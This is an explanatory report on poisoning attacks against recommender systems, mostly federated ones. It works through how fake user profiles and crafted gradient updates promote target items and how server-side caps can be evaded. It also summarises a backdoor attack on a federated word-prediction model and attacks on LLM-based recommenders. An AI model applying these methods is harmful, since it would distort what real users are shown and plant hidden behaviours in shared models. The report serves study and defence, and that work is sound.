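# Data poisoning and model poisoning in recommender systems when training data stays on user devices

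## How recommenders learn, centrally and on user devices

A recommender system is software that ranks a catalogue of items, such as films, products or games, separately for each user. It learns the rankings from interactions, which are records of what users clicked, bought, watched or rated. Anyone who can tamper with this training can change what other people see. Data poisoning adds false interactions, which the system processes like all the others. Model poisoning is possible only when outside machines help with the training. The attacker sends the system false changes to the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

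In a federated recommender, phones and laptops keep their owners' interactions, use them to compute how the shared model should change, and send only those changes to a server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes the benefit as data minimisation, and adds that the basic scheme has no formal privacy guarantee. A participating device or account is a client, and what it uploads in one round of training is an update. Data poisoning and model poisoning both act on the same arithmetic, which is short enough to follow by hand.

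### From a table of choices to a ranking

A recommender's interaction data can be arranged in a table with one row per user and one column per item. A cell holds a 1 if the user has interacted with the item and is otherwise empty. Nearly all cells are empty. MovieLens-1M, a public collection of film ratings that many researchers use for testing, has 6,040 users, 3,706 films and 1,000,209 interactions (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022, *FedRecAttack*), so 95.53% of its table is empty. For Steam-200K, a dataset from the games platform Steam, 99.40% of the table is empty.

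Matrix factorisation is a standard way to rank the items behind the blank cells. It gives each user $u$ a short list of numbers, the user vector $\mathbf{w}_u$, and each item $i$ an item vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ of the same length. The predicted score is their dot product:

$$\hat{x}_{ui} = \mathbf{w}_u \cdot \mathbf{v}_i = \sum_f w_{uf}\, v_{if}$$

The system sorts the items the user has not yet interacted with by this score and shows the top $K$. Rong and colleagues used vectors of 32 numbers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PipAttack*, used 64 and fed the vectors into a small neural network instead of taking their dot product. For an example with two numbers per vector, suppose Ana's vector is (2, 1), film A's is (0.5, 0) and film B's is (0, 1). Both films score 1 for Ana.

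Ana has watched A and not B. That should break the tie, but it is less obvious what an empty cell is worth as evidence. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, pointed out that empty cells mix items a user dislikes with items the user would like and has not come across. The usual practice had been to fill them with zeros. A model flexible enough to fit such a table perfectly would then predict zero for every item it was supposed to rank. Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), works on pairs. It assumes that a user prefers any item they interacted with to any item they did not, and assumes nothing about two watched films or two unwatched ones. For a chosen item $i$ and an unchosen item $j$ the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

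$$L = -\ln \sigma(d), \qquad d = \hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}, \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $\sigma(d)$ lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the probability that the user prefers $i$ to $j$. The full method also penalises large parameter values, but the example can leave out this penalty.

Training moves each vector a small step against the gradient, that is, in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The gradients are

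$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{v}_i} = -(1-\sigma(d))\,\mathbf{w}_u, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{v}_j} = (1-\sigma(d))\,\mathbf{w}_u, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_u} = -(1-\sigma(d))(\mathbf{v}_i-\mathbf{v}_j)$$

Ana's scores for the two films are tied, so $d = 0$ and $\sigma(d) = 0.5$. The gradient is −0.5 × (2, 1) = (−1, −0.5) for film A and (1, 0.5) for film B. With a step size of 0.1, film A moves to (0.6, 0.05), film B to (−0.1, 0.95), and Ana's own vector to (2.025, 0.95). Her scores are now about 1.26 for A and 0.70 for B.

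The gradient for a single item is the user's vector times a number between −1 and 1. So film A's vector has moved towards Ana's, and the film now scores higher for everybody whose vector points in roughly the same direction as hers, including people who have never heard of it. This is how a recommender generalises from one person to another, and also why a few fake participants can affect many real ones. The step shrinks once the model has the order right. If A were already 4 points ahead of B, the multiplier would be only 0.018. Because the multiplier stays between −1 and 1, the user's vector and the number of pairs limit the size of an honestly computed update, whereas an attacker can make up an update of any size unless the server imposes a limit.

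In central training, the operator holds the whole table. It draws a random triple of user, chosen item and unchosen item, takes the step above, and repeats. Rendle and colleagues found that random draws converge much faster than working through one user after another. On a Netflix sample, a model with 8 numbers per vector trained on BPR's pairwise loss ranked items about as well as a model with 128 numbers per vector trained on a weighted squared error.

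### One round on user devices

Now suppose that Ana's interactions stay on Ana's phone. Rong and colleagues describe a typical procedure. Before training starts, the phone initializes Ana's user vector and randomly draws as many unwatched films as Ana has watched, to pair with the watched ones. The server holds the item vectors. In each round, it picks a batch of clients and sends them the current item vectors. In Zhang and colleagues' PipAttack experiments, 10% of clients took part in each round on MovieLens and 5% on a dataset of Amazon phone products.

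Ana's phone then computes the same gradients as before. It immediately applies the one for Ana's user vector and does not share it. It sends the server only the nonzero film gradients. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this version, in which a client uploads only the rows for items used in its own training. If A and B were Ana's only pair, the phone would upload (−1, −0.5) for A, (1, 0.5) for B, and nothing for the rest of the catalogue.

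The server collects the rows that arrive for each item and combines them:

$$\mathbf{v}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{v}_i - \eta \sum_{c} \nabla \mathbf{v}_i^{(c)}$$

where $c$ runs over the clients in the batch and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a second client, Ben's phone, drew film A as one of Ben's unwatched films and sends (0.4, −0.2) for it. The two rows add up to (−0.6, −0.7), and film A moves from (0.5, 0) to (0.56, 0.07), less far towards Ana than Ana's phone alone would have taken it. The server starts the next round with the new vectors and another batch.

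The server combines the clients' uploads using a formula called the aggregation rule, which varies between systems. Rong and colleagues use a plain sum, and their clients add random noise to their uploads before sending them. The PipAttack experiments use an average. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the common choice as a weighted average, in which clients with more interactions count for more. In all these versions, the server uses whatever numbers it receives, and the basic procedure doesn't check that a row corresponds to a film somebody watched.

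| | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | The operator stores everyone's | Each device keeps its own user's |
| User vectors | On the operator's server | Each on its user's device |
| Item vectors | On the operator's server; users see only the resulting lists | On the server, which sends copies to the clients in every round |
| Individual updates | The operator computes them from the stored interactions | Each client computes its own; the server receives them, or only their sum if cryptography hides the rest |

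The difference shown in the third row of the table helps attackers. A shopper on a centrally trained site never sees the item vectors, whereas every client of a federated recommender gets a fresh copy of them whenever the server selects it. The privacy described in the first row is also not complete. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* that a server can work out a user's ratings from two successive unencrypted updates.

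### Origins and varieties

Google researchers proposed federated learning for training models across mobile phones. Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues (2019) later applied it to collaborative filtering, the family of methods that includes matrix factorisation, in *Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System*. They believed theirs was the first federated collaborative filter. Their motive was European data-protection law, which requires users to opt in before a company collects their data. Many users never opt in, and models perform worse with less data.

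The item vectors were the technical obstacle, because the standard method of the time computed each one with a formula that needed all the user vectors in one place. Ammad-ud-din and colleagues kept that kind of exact solution for the user vectors, which a device can compute alone, but used gradients for the item vectors. The gradient for an item is a sum with one term per user, so each device can compute its own term and the server can add them up. On MovieLens and a company dataset, accuracy was statistically similar to that of the central method.

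By 2025, Mi and colleagues had sorted the field into four types. Collaborative systems learn from interactions alone, cross-domain systems link data from several services, multimodal systems add content such as images and text, and the fourth type builds on large language models. A client may be one person's device or a whole company. Some designs have no server, and clients exchange parameters with their neighbours instead. Most research has studied collaborative systems, which typically have one user per client. The attacks below assume a collaborative system of this kind with a central server.

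Federated recommenders have been studied much more than they have been used live. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran one for 53 days with 22 participants and a catalogue of 8,807 titles. They wrote that the effect of federated recommendation on real users' behaviour was still largely unexplored. The attack experiments replay public datasets on researchers' own machines.

### Few clients for each item

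In most federated learning, every client can usefully update every parameter. A phone that helps train an image classifier adjusts all of the classifier's weights, whatever pictures it holds. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this dense aggregation in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*. They call a parameter vector sparsely aggregated if it has at least one element that only some clients can meaningfully update. Item vectors fit this definition because Ana's phone can't produce a meaningful update for films outside her pairs.

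If the server took, say, a median over all clients for every item, most entries would be zeros from clients that didn't train on the item, and the item's vector would hardly change. Zhang and colleagues therefore aggregate each item separately, using only the clients that sent an update for it.

Sparse aggregation results from the choice of loss and is not essential to a federated system. The 2019 method of Ammad-ud-din and colleagues used a squared error over the whole table, including blank entries, so by their formula a client generally has a non-zero gradient for every item in the catalogue. Sending all of these gradients takes a lot of bandwidth. With BPR and a sample of unchosen items, a client sends gradients for only a small fraction of the catalogue, and later work mostly builds on this kind of sampling.

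The number of clients that send updates for an item depends on its popularity, which varies widely between items. A person has time for only a few dozen or a few hundred titles, however large the catalogue is. Users in Steam-200K average 31 interactions in a catalogue of 5,134 games. Many people also choose the same well-known items, and recommenders reinforce this by showing popular items more often than their popularity warrants, a tendency called popularity bias. In the Steam data that Zhang and colleagues plot, 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions. They model the distribution as a power law, $p(x) = Cx^{-\beta}$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that an item has $x$ interactions. The many items with few interactions form the long tail.

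Items receive slightly more rows than their interaction counts suggest, because clients also send rows for the unchosen items they draw. With one such draw per interaction, the clients in Steam-200K would make about 114,700 draws, or around 22 per game. Even a game that nobody has picked would then receive rows from around 22 of the 3,753 clients, all pushing it away from those users. In a round that includes 5% of the clients, the game would receive about one row. A small group of attackers can easily outnumber the honest clients on such an item, which weakens any defence that relies on an honest majority.

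### What attackers want, and how researchers measure success

An attacker may want to promote a target item, so that it appears in more people's lists, or to demote it. Yin and colleagues class both as targeted attacks. An untargeted attack degrades the recommender as a whole. Zhang and colleagues (2025) formulate the untargeted attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses the malicious updates that most increase the honest users' total loss from one round to the next.

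Most of the literature studies promotion, largely because attackers can profit from it. The PipAttack paper leaves out demotion on the ground that it works analogously. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, but the two are probably not symmetric in practice, because someone promoting an obscure item competes with rows from a handful of honest users, while someone demoting a bestseller competes with rows from thousands. An attack can also combine the two goals. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) promotes an item to one group of users, such as people who have bought certain medicines, while demoting it for everyone else so that fewer people notice. "Spattack" is also the name of the method in the 2025 work on sparse aggregation, so this report calls the method of Yan and colleagues the "subgroup attack" and the other the "sparse-aggregation attack".

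An attacker can use compromised clients or fake users. A compromised client is a real user's device that the attacker has taken over, or whose owner the attacker pays. It has a genuine history, and in the PipAttack experiments such clients behave normally for several rounds before the attack begins. A fake user is an account or client that the attacker created. Yin and colleagues consider compromise costly and fake users the more realistic threat, since one machine can pose as many clients. However, a fake user has no history and so no honest update to imitate. Adding fake users also increases the total number of clients, whereas compromising existing ones does not. For fake users to make up 5% of the clients in a system with 3,753 real users, the attacker has to add about 197.

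The exposure ratio, ER@K, is one of two measures used in nearly every experiment. It is the share of users whose top $K$ recommendations include the target item. Users who have already interacted with the item are not counted, because the system would not recommend it to them again. If 40 of 1,000 users already own a game and it appears in the top 10 of 240 others, ER@10 is 240/960, or 25%. For comparison, if each user were recommended five films drawn at random from MovieLens-1M, any one film would have an ER@5 of a little over 0.1%. When there are several target items, Yan and colleagues compute the ratio for each item and average over items, while Rong and colleagues compute a ratio for each user and average over users.

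The hit ratio, HR@K, measures how well the recommender predicts users' choices. Researchers hide one item that each user chose, train on the rest, and compute the fraction of users whose top $K$ recommendations include their hidden item. An attacker who wants to promote an item unnoticed aims for a high ER@K while leaving HR@K unchanged, whereas one who wants to degrade the system tries to lower HR@K.

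Papers use "HR" for both accuracy and exposure. In the PipAttack paper, HR@K measures accuracy, as above. Yin and colleagues use HR@K for the target hit ratio, which measures exposure. An HR@10 of 70% can therefore mean either that the recommender finds most users' hidden items or that an attacker has put one product in front of most users, and readers can tell which only from the paper's definition.

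## Data poisoning: fake interactions

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds rows to the interaction table but does not interfere with the operator's training. Each row is a profile, the set of one fake user's interactions. Much of the literature calls this kind of attack a shilling attack or a profile injection attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, define the attacker's budget in a way that later work largely keeps. On a service with $m$ real users, the attacker can add $\alpha m$ fake ones, each of whom can rate at most $B$ items within a fixed range. On a service that records only clicks or purchases, a fake user can only interact with an item or not.

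The operator still picks the loss, the step size and the starting vectors, and its software computes the fake users' vectors. The attacker can therefore affect the recommendations only through interactions that a real customer could also have produced.

### How a fake profile moves an item

Suppose an attacker wants to promote a film that nobody has watched and whose vector is (0, 0). Ana's vector is (2, 1), so her score for the film is 0. A fake user interacts with the film and with several others watched by people with tastes similar to Ana's. Training moves the fake user's vector towards those of the films it interacted with, as it would for a real user, to, say, (1, 0.5).

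Training then draws the target as the fake user's chosen film and another film at (0, 0) as the unchosen one. The two scores are tied, so the target's gradient is −0.5 × (1, 0.5), and a step of size 0.1 moves the target to (0.05, 0.025). Ana's score for it is now 0.125, although Ana has done nothing. After ten such steps, one for each of ten fake profiles, the target is at about (0.44, 0.22) and Ana's score for it is 1.09. Film B scored 0.70 at the end of the earlier example, so the target now ranks above B in Ana's list.

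The other films in the profile, known as filler items, determine which way the target's vector moves. If a profile contained only the target, nothing would connect the fake user to Ana. The fake user's vector would come to point the same way as the target's, and training would lengthen the target's vector in whatever direction it already pointed.

The example leaves out the real users, who also pull on the target. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, work out how much they matter in a matrix factorisation model trained on ratings with a squared error. If a fake user with vector $\mathbf{z}$ raises the rating $r$ of target item $t$ slightly, the target's vector changes at the rate

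$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{v}_t}{\partial r} = \Big(\lambda \mathbf{I} + \sum_{u} \mathbf{w}_u \mathbf{w}_u^{\top} + \mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^{\top}\Big)^{-1} \mathbf{z}$$

The sum runs over the real users who have rated the target, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large values. The formula is approximate because it holds the real users' vectors fixed. The target moves in a direction that depends on the fake user's vector, and it moves less the more real ratings it has, so obscure items are the easiest to move. If every user's vector is the single number 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the rate is 1/3.1, or 0.32, for an item with two real ratings and 1/201.1, or 0.005, for an item with 200.

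### Profiles built by a fixed rule

The simplest fake profiles ignore how the recommender works. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) names the random attack and the average attack as early methods. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, add the bandwagon attack, which favours well-known items. In all three attacks, the fake user gives the target item the highest rating or clicks on it, but the filler items differ.

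| Profile | Filler items | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random items from the catalogue | Close to the average rating on the whole service | The catalogue and one average |
| Average | Random items from the catalogue | Close to each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few very popular items plus random ones | High for the popular items | Which items are popular |
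| Popular | Very popular items only | High | Which items are popular |

None of these attacks requires access to the interaction table. Many services publish average ratings and bestseller lists. If a service records only interactions, there are no ratings to imitate, so the average attack is the same as the random one.

Randomly chosen filler items have unrelated audiences, so the fake user's vector doesn't point towards any particular group of users. Popular fillers bring the vector closer to those of many real users, but many other well-liked items also compete for places in those users' recommendation lists.

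### Choosing the interactions by optimisation

An attacker who can predict how the recommender will respond can search for the best profiles. Li and colleagues formulated this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\tilde{D}} \; R\big(\theta^*(\tilde{D})\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\tilde{D}) = \arg\min_{\theta} \big[\, L(\theta; D) + L(\theta; \tilde{D}) \,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the real data, $\tilde{D}$ is the set of fake profiles within the budget, $L$ is the training loss, and $R$ measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. In the inner problem, the operator trains the model as usual on the combined data. The attacker solves the outer problem and can affect the model $\theta^*$ only through $\tilde{D}$.

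Finding the best fake profiles exactly would take too much computation. One of the datasets that Fang and colleagues used, from the review site Yelp, has 25,229 items. The 20 filler items in a single profile can be chosen in more than $10^{69}$ ways, and evaluating any one choice exactly requires retraining the recommender. Most of the research is about ways to avoid this computation.

The gradient of the training loss is zero at the solution of the inner problem. Li and colleagues assume that this remains true when a fake rating changes slightly, and differentiate the condition. This gives a formula like the one above, from which they get the direction in which to change each fake rating. The attacker takes a step in that direction, cuts the ratings back to the permitted scale, retrains the model and repeats. The method optimises only the ratings and picks the items at random, which makes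 the fake profiles easy to tell from real ones. A second version therefore starts from each item's average rating, which makes the profiles more natural but loses some effectiveness. On MovieLens, both versions worked better for the attacker than giving random ratings to random items.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the whole interaction table and knows the algorithm and its settings. They acknowledge that this is extreme but defend it as a way to find the worst case.

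They measure the success of promotion by the target's total predicted rating, which is only loosely related to what users see. Raising a film's predicted rating from 2 to 3 for everybody changes no top-ten list if the tenth film in every list has a 4. Fang and colleagues therefore optimise a smooth approximation of the exposure ratio. They also use an influence function, which estimates how a trained model's predictions would change if one record were missing, without retraining the model. They use it to find the 400 real users who most affect the target's predictions, then tune the fake profiles to get the target into those users' lists. Finally, they keep the 20 best filler items but replace the optimised ratings with random draws around each item's average, so the attack relies on the choice of items and the filler ratings only make the profile look normal.

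The Yelp data has 11,534 users. The table gives ER@10, averaged over ten randomly chosen target items, for an attacker who knows everything. Without an attack, ER@10 was 0.15%.

| Fake users, as a share of real users | First method of Li and colleagues | Method of Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.5% | 16.2% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 41.6% | 44.2% |
| 3% | 49.2% | 54.3% |
| 5% | 64.4% | 68.1% |

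With 58 fake users (the 0.5% row), the newer method put an average target in front of 150 times as many people as before. Its better optimisation matters most when the attacker has few fake users. At 5%, the older method with its random filler items does almost as well. The influence function itself adds little. At the 3% budget, tuning the profiles for the 400 most influential users gave 54.3%, compared with 53.2% when tuning them for all users.

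Fang and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees only the part of the table closest to the target item and doesn't know the length of the model's vectors. The attack weakened as the visible part shrank, but still did better than Li and colleagues' second method.

Neural recommenders have no convenient formula for the effect of a fake rating, so Huang and colleagues train a stand-in for the target recommender and modify it to behave as if the attack had already succeeded. They use this "poison model" to predict which items each fake user would rate highly, and those predictions help them choose the filler items. In their main tests, the attacker has the whole table of ratings. They consider this realistic for sites such as Amazon and Yelp, where a program can collect the public ratings.

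With 5% fake users on MovieLens-1M, the method reached 0.99% of real users with a random target item, about 1.2 times as many as the best earlier attack. An attacker who saw only 30% of the ratings still reached 0.92%, presumably because a sample is enough to show which items share an audience. In a separate test on the smaller MovieLens-100K, an attacker who didn't know the neural network's design still increased the target's exposure about 5.5 times.

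The gap between 0.99% here and 68% on Yelp is far larger than any difference between attack methods. The two experiments used different recommenders, so they are only loosely comparable, but differences in the data probably explain part of the gap. Adding 5% fake users gives an average MovieLens-1M film about 300 fake ratings on top of 270 real ones, while an average Yelp business gets nearly 580 on top of 20. By the formula for the target's vector, the Yelp item should move much further. A success rate from one dataset is therefore of little use for predicting the rate on a service with a different number of interactions per item.

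### A test on live services

The experiments above all used public datasets, whereas *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) reports tests of fake interactions on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. The attacks targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A service can produce such a list without learned vectors, by counting how often the same visitor views two items and dividing by a quantity that grows with the items' popularity. The attacker adds fake joint views of the target and another item, called an anchor, until the target appears in the anchor's list.

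The researchers chose 40 target items on each service, 20 to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating quantities that the services didn't publish, then three weeks adding fake views from a single server. The limit on YouTube was about 2,400 joint views every twelve hours. By the end, each promoted video appeared on average in the lists of more than 200 anchor videos, which together had more than 600,000 views. The attack succeeded on more than half of the chosen anchors. An average target entered the lists of more than 20 restaurants on Yelp and gained about 15 appearances on LinkedIn. Demotion needed more fake views than promotion because the attacker couldn't remove real joint views and had to raise several other items above the target instead.

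Yang and colleagues worked from public recommendation lists and, on YouTube, public view counts, without access to anyone's interaction history. They attribute the attack's weaker results on eBay to the site not showing how often people view an item. In their simulations, an attacker who knew only the recommendation lists achieved almost a third of the effect of one who knew every joint-view count.

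This is good evidence that fake interactions affected recommendations on large services in 2017. It is weaker evidence about the other systems in this literature, because the attacked lists probably relied on counts and the services have had nine years to improve their checks. The researchers also left out very popular anchors on YouTube, choosing videos with 500 to 10,000 views. They measured appearances in lists, not extra views or sales.

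### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to use fewer fake users or less information, and extends the attacks to newer kinds of recommender. On a platform with a million users, adding 1% more as fake users takes 10,000 accounts, which Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider hard to obtain in *IndirectAD*. Their method uses a second item, the trigger, which is easier to promote than the target. The fake profiles promote the trigger and also contain the target, so training moves the target's vector towards the trigger's. The attacker doesn't know what model the service uses, but sees part of the data and trains a substitute model on it.

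On a dataset of Amazon books, ten fake users, or 0.1%, raised the share of targeted users with the target item in their top 20 from zero to 1.14% when the service used a form of matrix factorisation. An earlier attack with the same number of fake users had no effect. All of the results for books are multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests that roughly 1,050 users were evaluated and that twelve of them had the target in their top 20. The evidence from MovieLens-1M is weaker. Three fake users raised exposure from 5.4% to 6.5%, but exposure without an attack was 5.4% in one set of runs and 5.8% in the other, and some of the smaller gains on this dataset are no larger than that difference. The method appears to reduce the number of fake accounts needed for a measurable effect, but the effect is small.

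Many services also use attributes such as age, gender and occupation, so a fake profile with plausible ratings may fail if the ratings don't fit its attributes. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) copies attributes from real users and trains a neural network to generate matching ratings. A second network is trained to distinguish real combinations of ratings and attributes from generated ones, and the first is trained to produce combinations that the second classifies as real. The attacker can do this without the service's internal parameters, but needs real ratings and attributes for training. Research datasets include both, but a live service is unlikely to publish its customers' ages and occupations with their ratings.

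Some newer recommenders turn a user's history into text and use a language model to predict the next item. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, attack such a system without knowing the model or its instructions. The attacker sees 20% of the interactions and can send the recommender a limited number of queries. The attacker uses these to reconstruct likely instructions and train a smaller substitute model, then uses that model to write the fake histories. The attacker also rewrites the promoted item's title to resemble those of popular items, which goes beyond data poisoning and requires control of the product listing.

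The attacks used 2% fake users to promote the five least popular items in each dataset. On Amazon beauty products, ER@10 rose nearly fourfold, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, but in a dataset of 40,226 users this means about 800 fake users got a target into the top ten of about 12 more people. On the book site Goodreads, no attack got a target into anyone's top ten. Very obscure items seem hard to promote in this kind of system, even with a fairly large share of fake users.

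Generative recommenders give each item a short code and produce the code of the next item piece by piece, as a language model produces words. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) try to make such a system recommend the target to people who have just interacted with a particular popular item, again called a trigger. Their attacker has no interaction table, only the catalogue and the ability to query the recommender. Each fake history ends with the trigger followed by the target.

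The order of the items had a large effect. On a dataset of Amazon industrial products with 1% fake histories, random items followed by the target raised the target's top-ten rate by 0.1 percentage points, while placing the trigger immediately before the target raised it by 43.3 points. The full method, which also uses queries to choose the items before the trigger, raised it by 52.4 points. Choosing these items helped more with half the budget, when the full method raised the rate by 36.7 points and the best alternative raised it by 22.7. On office products with 1% fake histories, the full method raised the rate by 33.9 points, barely more than the 33.5 points achieved with random items before the trigger.

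These figures can't be compared with an ER@10 from the earlier experiments, because they cover only histories that end with the trigger. If 1% of a service's users had just interacted with the trigger, a rise of 52 points among them would add about half a point to the target's exposure across all users. But a seller who wants to reach the buyers of one popular product may care only about those users.

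## Model poisoning: crafted updates

Fake profiles still go through the normal training software, but in a federated recommender that software runs on the clients, and a client can skip it. Suppose the server has sent out the item vectors as a table $V$ with one row per item. An honest client $u$, with user vector $\mathbf{w}_u$ and interactions $D_u$, computes the gradient of its loss and uploads

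$$G_u = \nabla_V\, L(\mathbf{w}_u, V; D_u)$$

In data poisoning, the attacker invents $D_u$ and the client computes $G_u$ as usual, whereas in model poisoning the attacker picks $G_u$ directly. Zhang and colleagues define the PipAttack problem as replacing each malicious client's real gradient, in every round, with one that makes the target item as likely as possible to reach honest users' lists. A malicious client could also upload exactly the gradient a fake profile would have produced, so a crafted update can do anything fake data can. It is less obvious whether fake data can do everything a crafted update can.

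An attacker with no limits could overwrite the whole model, so experiments usually impose limits. For FedRecAttack, Rong and colleagues cap the length of each row of an update at 1 and by default allow 60 nonzero rows per client. They argue that very large values, or rows for too much of the catalogue, would expose the attacker. The fake profiles in their comparison runs contain 30 items, and the client draws one unchosen item for each chosen one, which also produces 60 rows.

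### From faulty machines to attackers

The idea is older than federated recommenders. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) studied training that an operator splits across many machines. In distributed computing, a Byzantine failure is completely arbitrary behaviour by one of the machines. Blanchard and colleagues named stalled processes and biased data samples as practical causes, but they analysed the worst case, in which the faulty machines know every other machine's updates and work together.

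They proved that one such machine can dictate the result whenever the server combines updates linearly, as a sum or an average does. If the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i \mathbf{g}_i$ and the last machine wants the result to be $\mathbf{t}$, it sends

$$\mathbf{g}_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(\mathbf{t} - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i \mathbf{g}_i\Big)$$

In the earlier example, Ana's and Ben's rows for film A added up to (−0.6, −0.7). A third client can make the total (3, 0) by sending (3.6, 0.7), or cancel the update to the film by sending (0.6, 0.7). In their work on sparse aggregation, Zhang and colleagues point out that one client could stop the training altogether by cancelling the update for every item. But the client would have to know the honest clients' rows, which ordinary clients never see.

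*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) presented model poisoning as a new class of attack on federated learning. The attacker controls a client's data, its training procedure and the update it submits, and can change any of these from round to round. The attacker trains a model with a hidden extra behaviour, such as finishing a certain sentence with a certain brand name. The client then multiplies its update, by 100 in the experiments, to offset the shrinkage caused by averaging. In a word-prediction test with about 83,000 participants, the attack reached 50% success with 0.01% of them (about 8), while data poisoning needed 2.5% (about 2,100). The paper's introduction gives the figure for data poisoning as 400, so model poisoning needed either about 50 or about 250 times fewer participants.

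In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), one of ten clients was malicious and multiplied its update by ten. After three rounds, the shared image classifier labeled one particular sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, while still performing well on other images. This kind of attacker wants training to succeed in every other respect, whereas the attacker in the Byzantine literature wants it to fail. Research on recommenders includes attackers with both aims.

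### How far one client can move an item

In the FedRecAttack settings, the server adds up the updates and uses a step size of 0.01. To follow a single item, this example replaces BPR's loss with a simpler one, $-\ln \sigma(s)$, where $s = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}$ is a fake user's score for the target. Its gradient with respect to the target's vector $\mathbf{v}$ is $-(1-\sigma(s))\,\mathbf{w}$. If $\mathbf{v}$ starts at zero, then $s = 0$, and if $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1, the fake interaction produces a gradient row of length 0.5, which moves the target by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A hundred fake users whose vectors all point the same way move it by 0.5, as does one crafted row of length 50.

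In the second round, the fake users' score for the target is 0.5. The multiplier $1-\sigma(s)$ has fallen to 0.38, so all hundred together move the target by only 0.38. In the tenth round they move it by 0.10. The crafted row doesn't depend on the score, so the attacker can send it again unchanged. The table shows how far the target moves if the fake users' vectors stay fixed and nobody else trains on the item.

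| Upload in each round | First round | Tenth round | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fake interaction | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 100 fake interactions | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.26 |
| 1 crafted row of length 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 crafted row of length 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 crafted rows of length 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If the server shortens every row to a length of at most 1, a crafted row is only twice as strong as a fake interaction in the first round, instead of 100 times as strong. But with a hundred clients using each attack, the crafted rows are about ten times as strong by the tenth round, because they stay at full strength after the fake interactions have weakened.

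Honest users make persistence matter more. Some of them will draw the target as an unchosen item, and their phones push it away with rows of length $\sigma(s)$, which grow as its score rises. Suppose $n_f$ fake users pull the target and $n_h$ honest ones push it, all with fixed vectors of length 1 in the same direction. The two sides balance when $n_f(1-\sigma(s)) = n_h\,\sigma(s)$, that is, at

$$s = \ln\frac{n_f}{n_h}$$

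An unpopular game in Steam-200K would get rows from around 22 honest clients. Against them, 100 fake interactions bring the score to 1.5, where it stays. With crafted rows capped at length 1, 23 are enough to keep the score rising for as long as training lasts, because each of the 22 honest rows is always shorter than 1. Real users' vectors point in many directions and also adjust to the attack, so the exact numbers won't carry over. But the score should still level off under fake interactions and keep rising under crafted rows, at least for items with few honest rows.

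Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a similar effect with word vectors. Each participant updated only the vectors of words in their own texts, so few honest updates overwrote a backdoor that relied on a rare sentence, and it lasted longer. Attacks on long-tail items should last longer for the same reason.

A cap on row length also fails to limit the attacker's influence if the server gives more weight to clients with more interactions, since a client can lie about how many it has. Mi and colleagues describe an attack called UA-FedRec that reports false interaction counts to gain more weight.

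### The shape of an honest update

Besides size and persistence, a crafted update has more freedom of direction. To see how much, take a client that computes one BPR gradient from all its pairs. Each pair adds a multiple of $\mathbf{w}_u$ to the rows of its two items, so however many pairs an item appears in, its row is a number $c_i$ times the client's user vector:

$$\mathbf{g}_i = c_i\,\mathbf{w}_u \ \text{ for every item } i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G_u = \mathbf{c}\,\mathbf{w}_u^{\top}$$

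A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of one vector. Ana's phone uploaded (−1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5), both multiples of Ana's vector (2, 1). A squared error on ratings gives the same structure, with the prediction error as the multiplier. Chai and colleagues used this structure in their proof that updates leak ratings. The numbers in any row are in the same proportions as those in the user vector, so a single row reveals the vector's direction.

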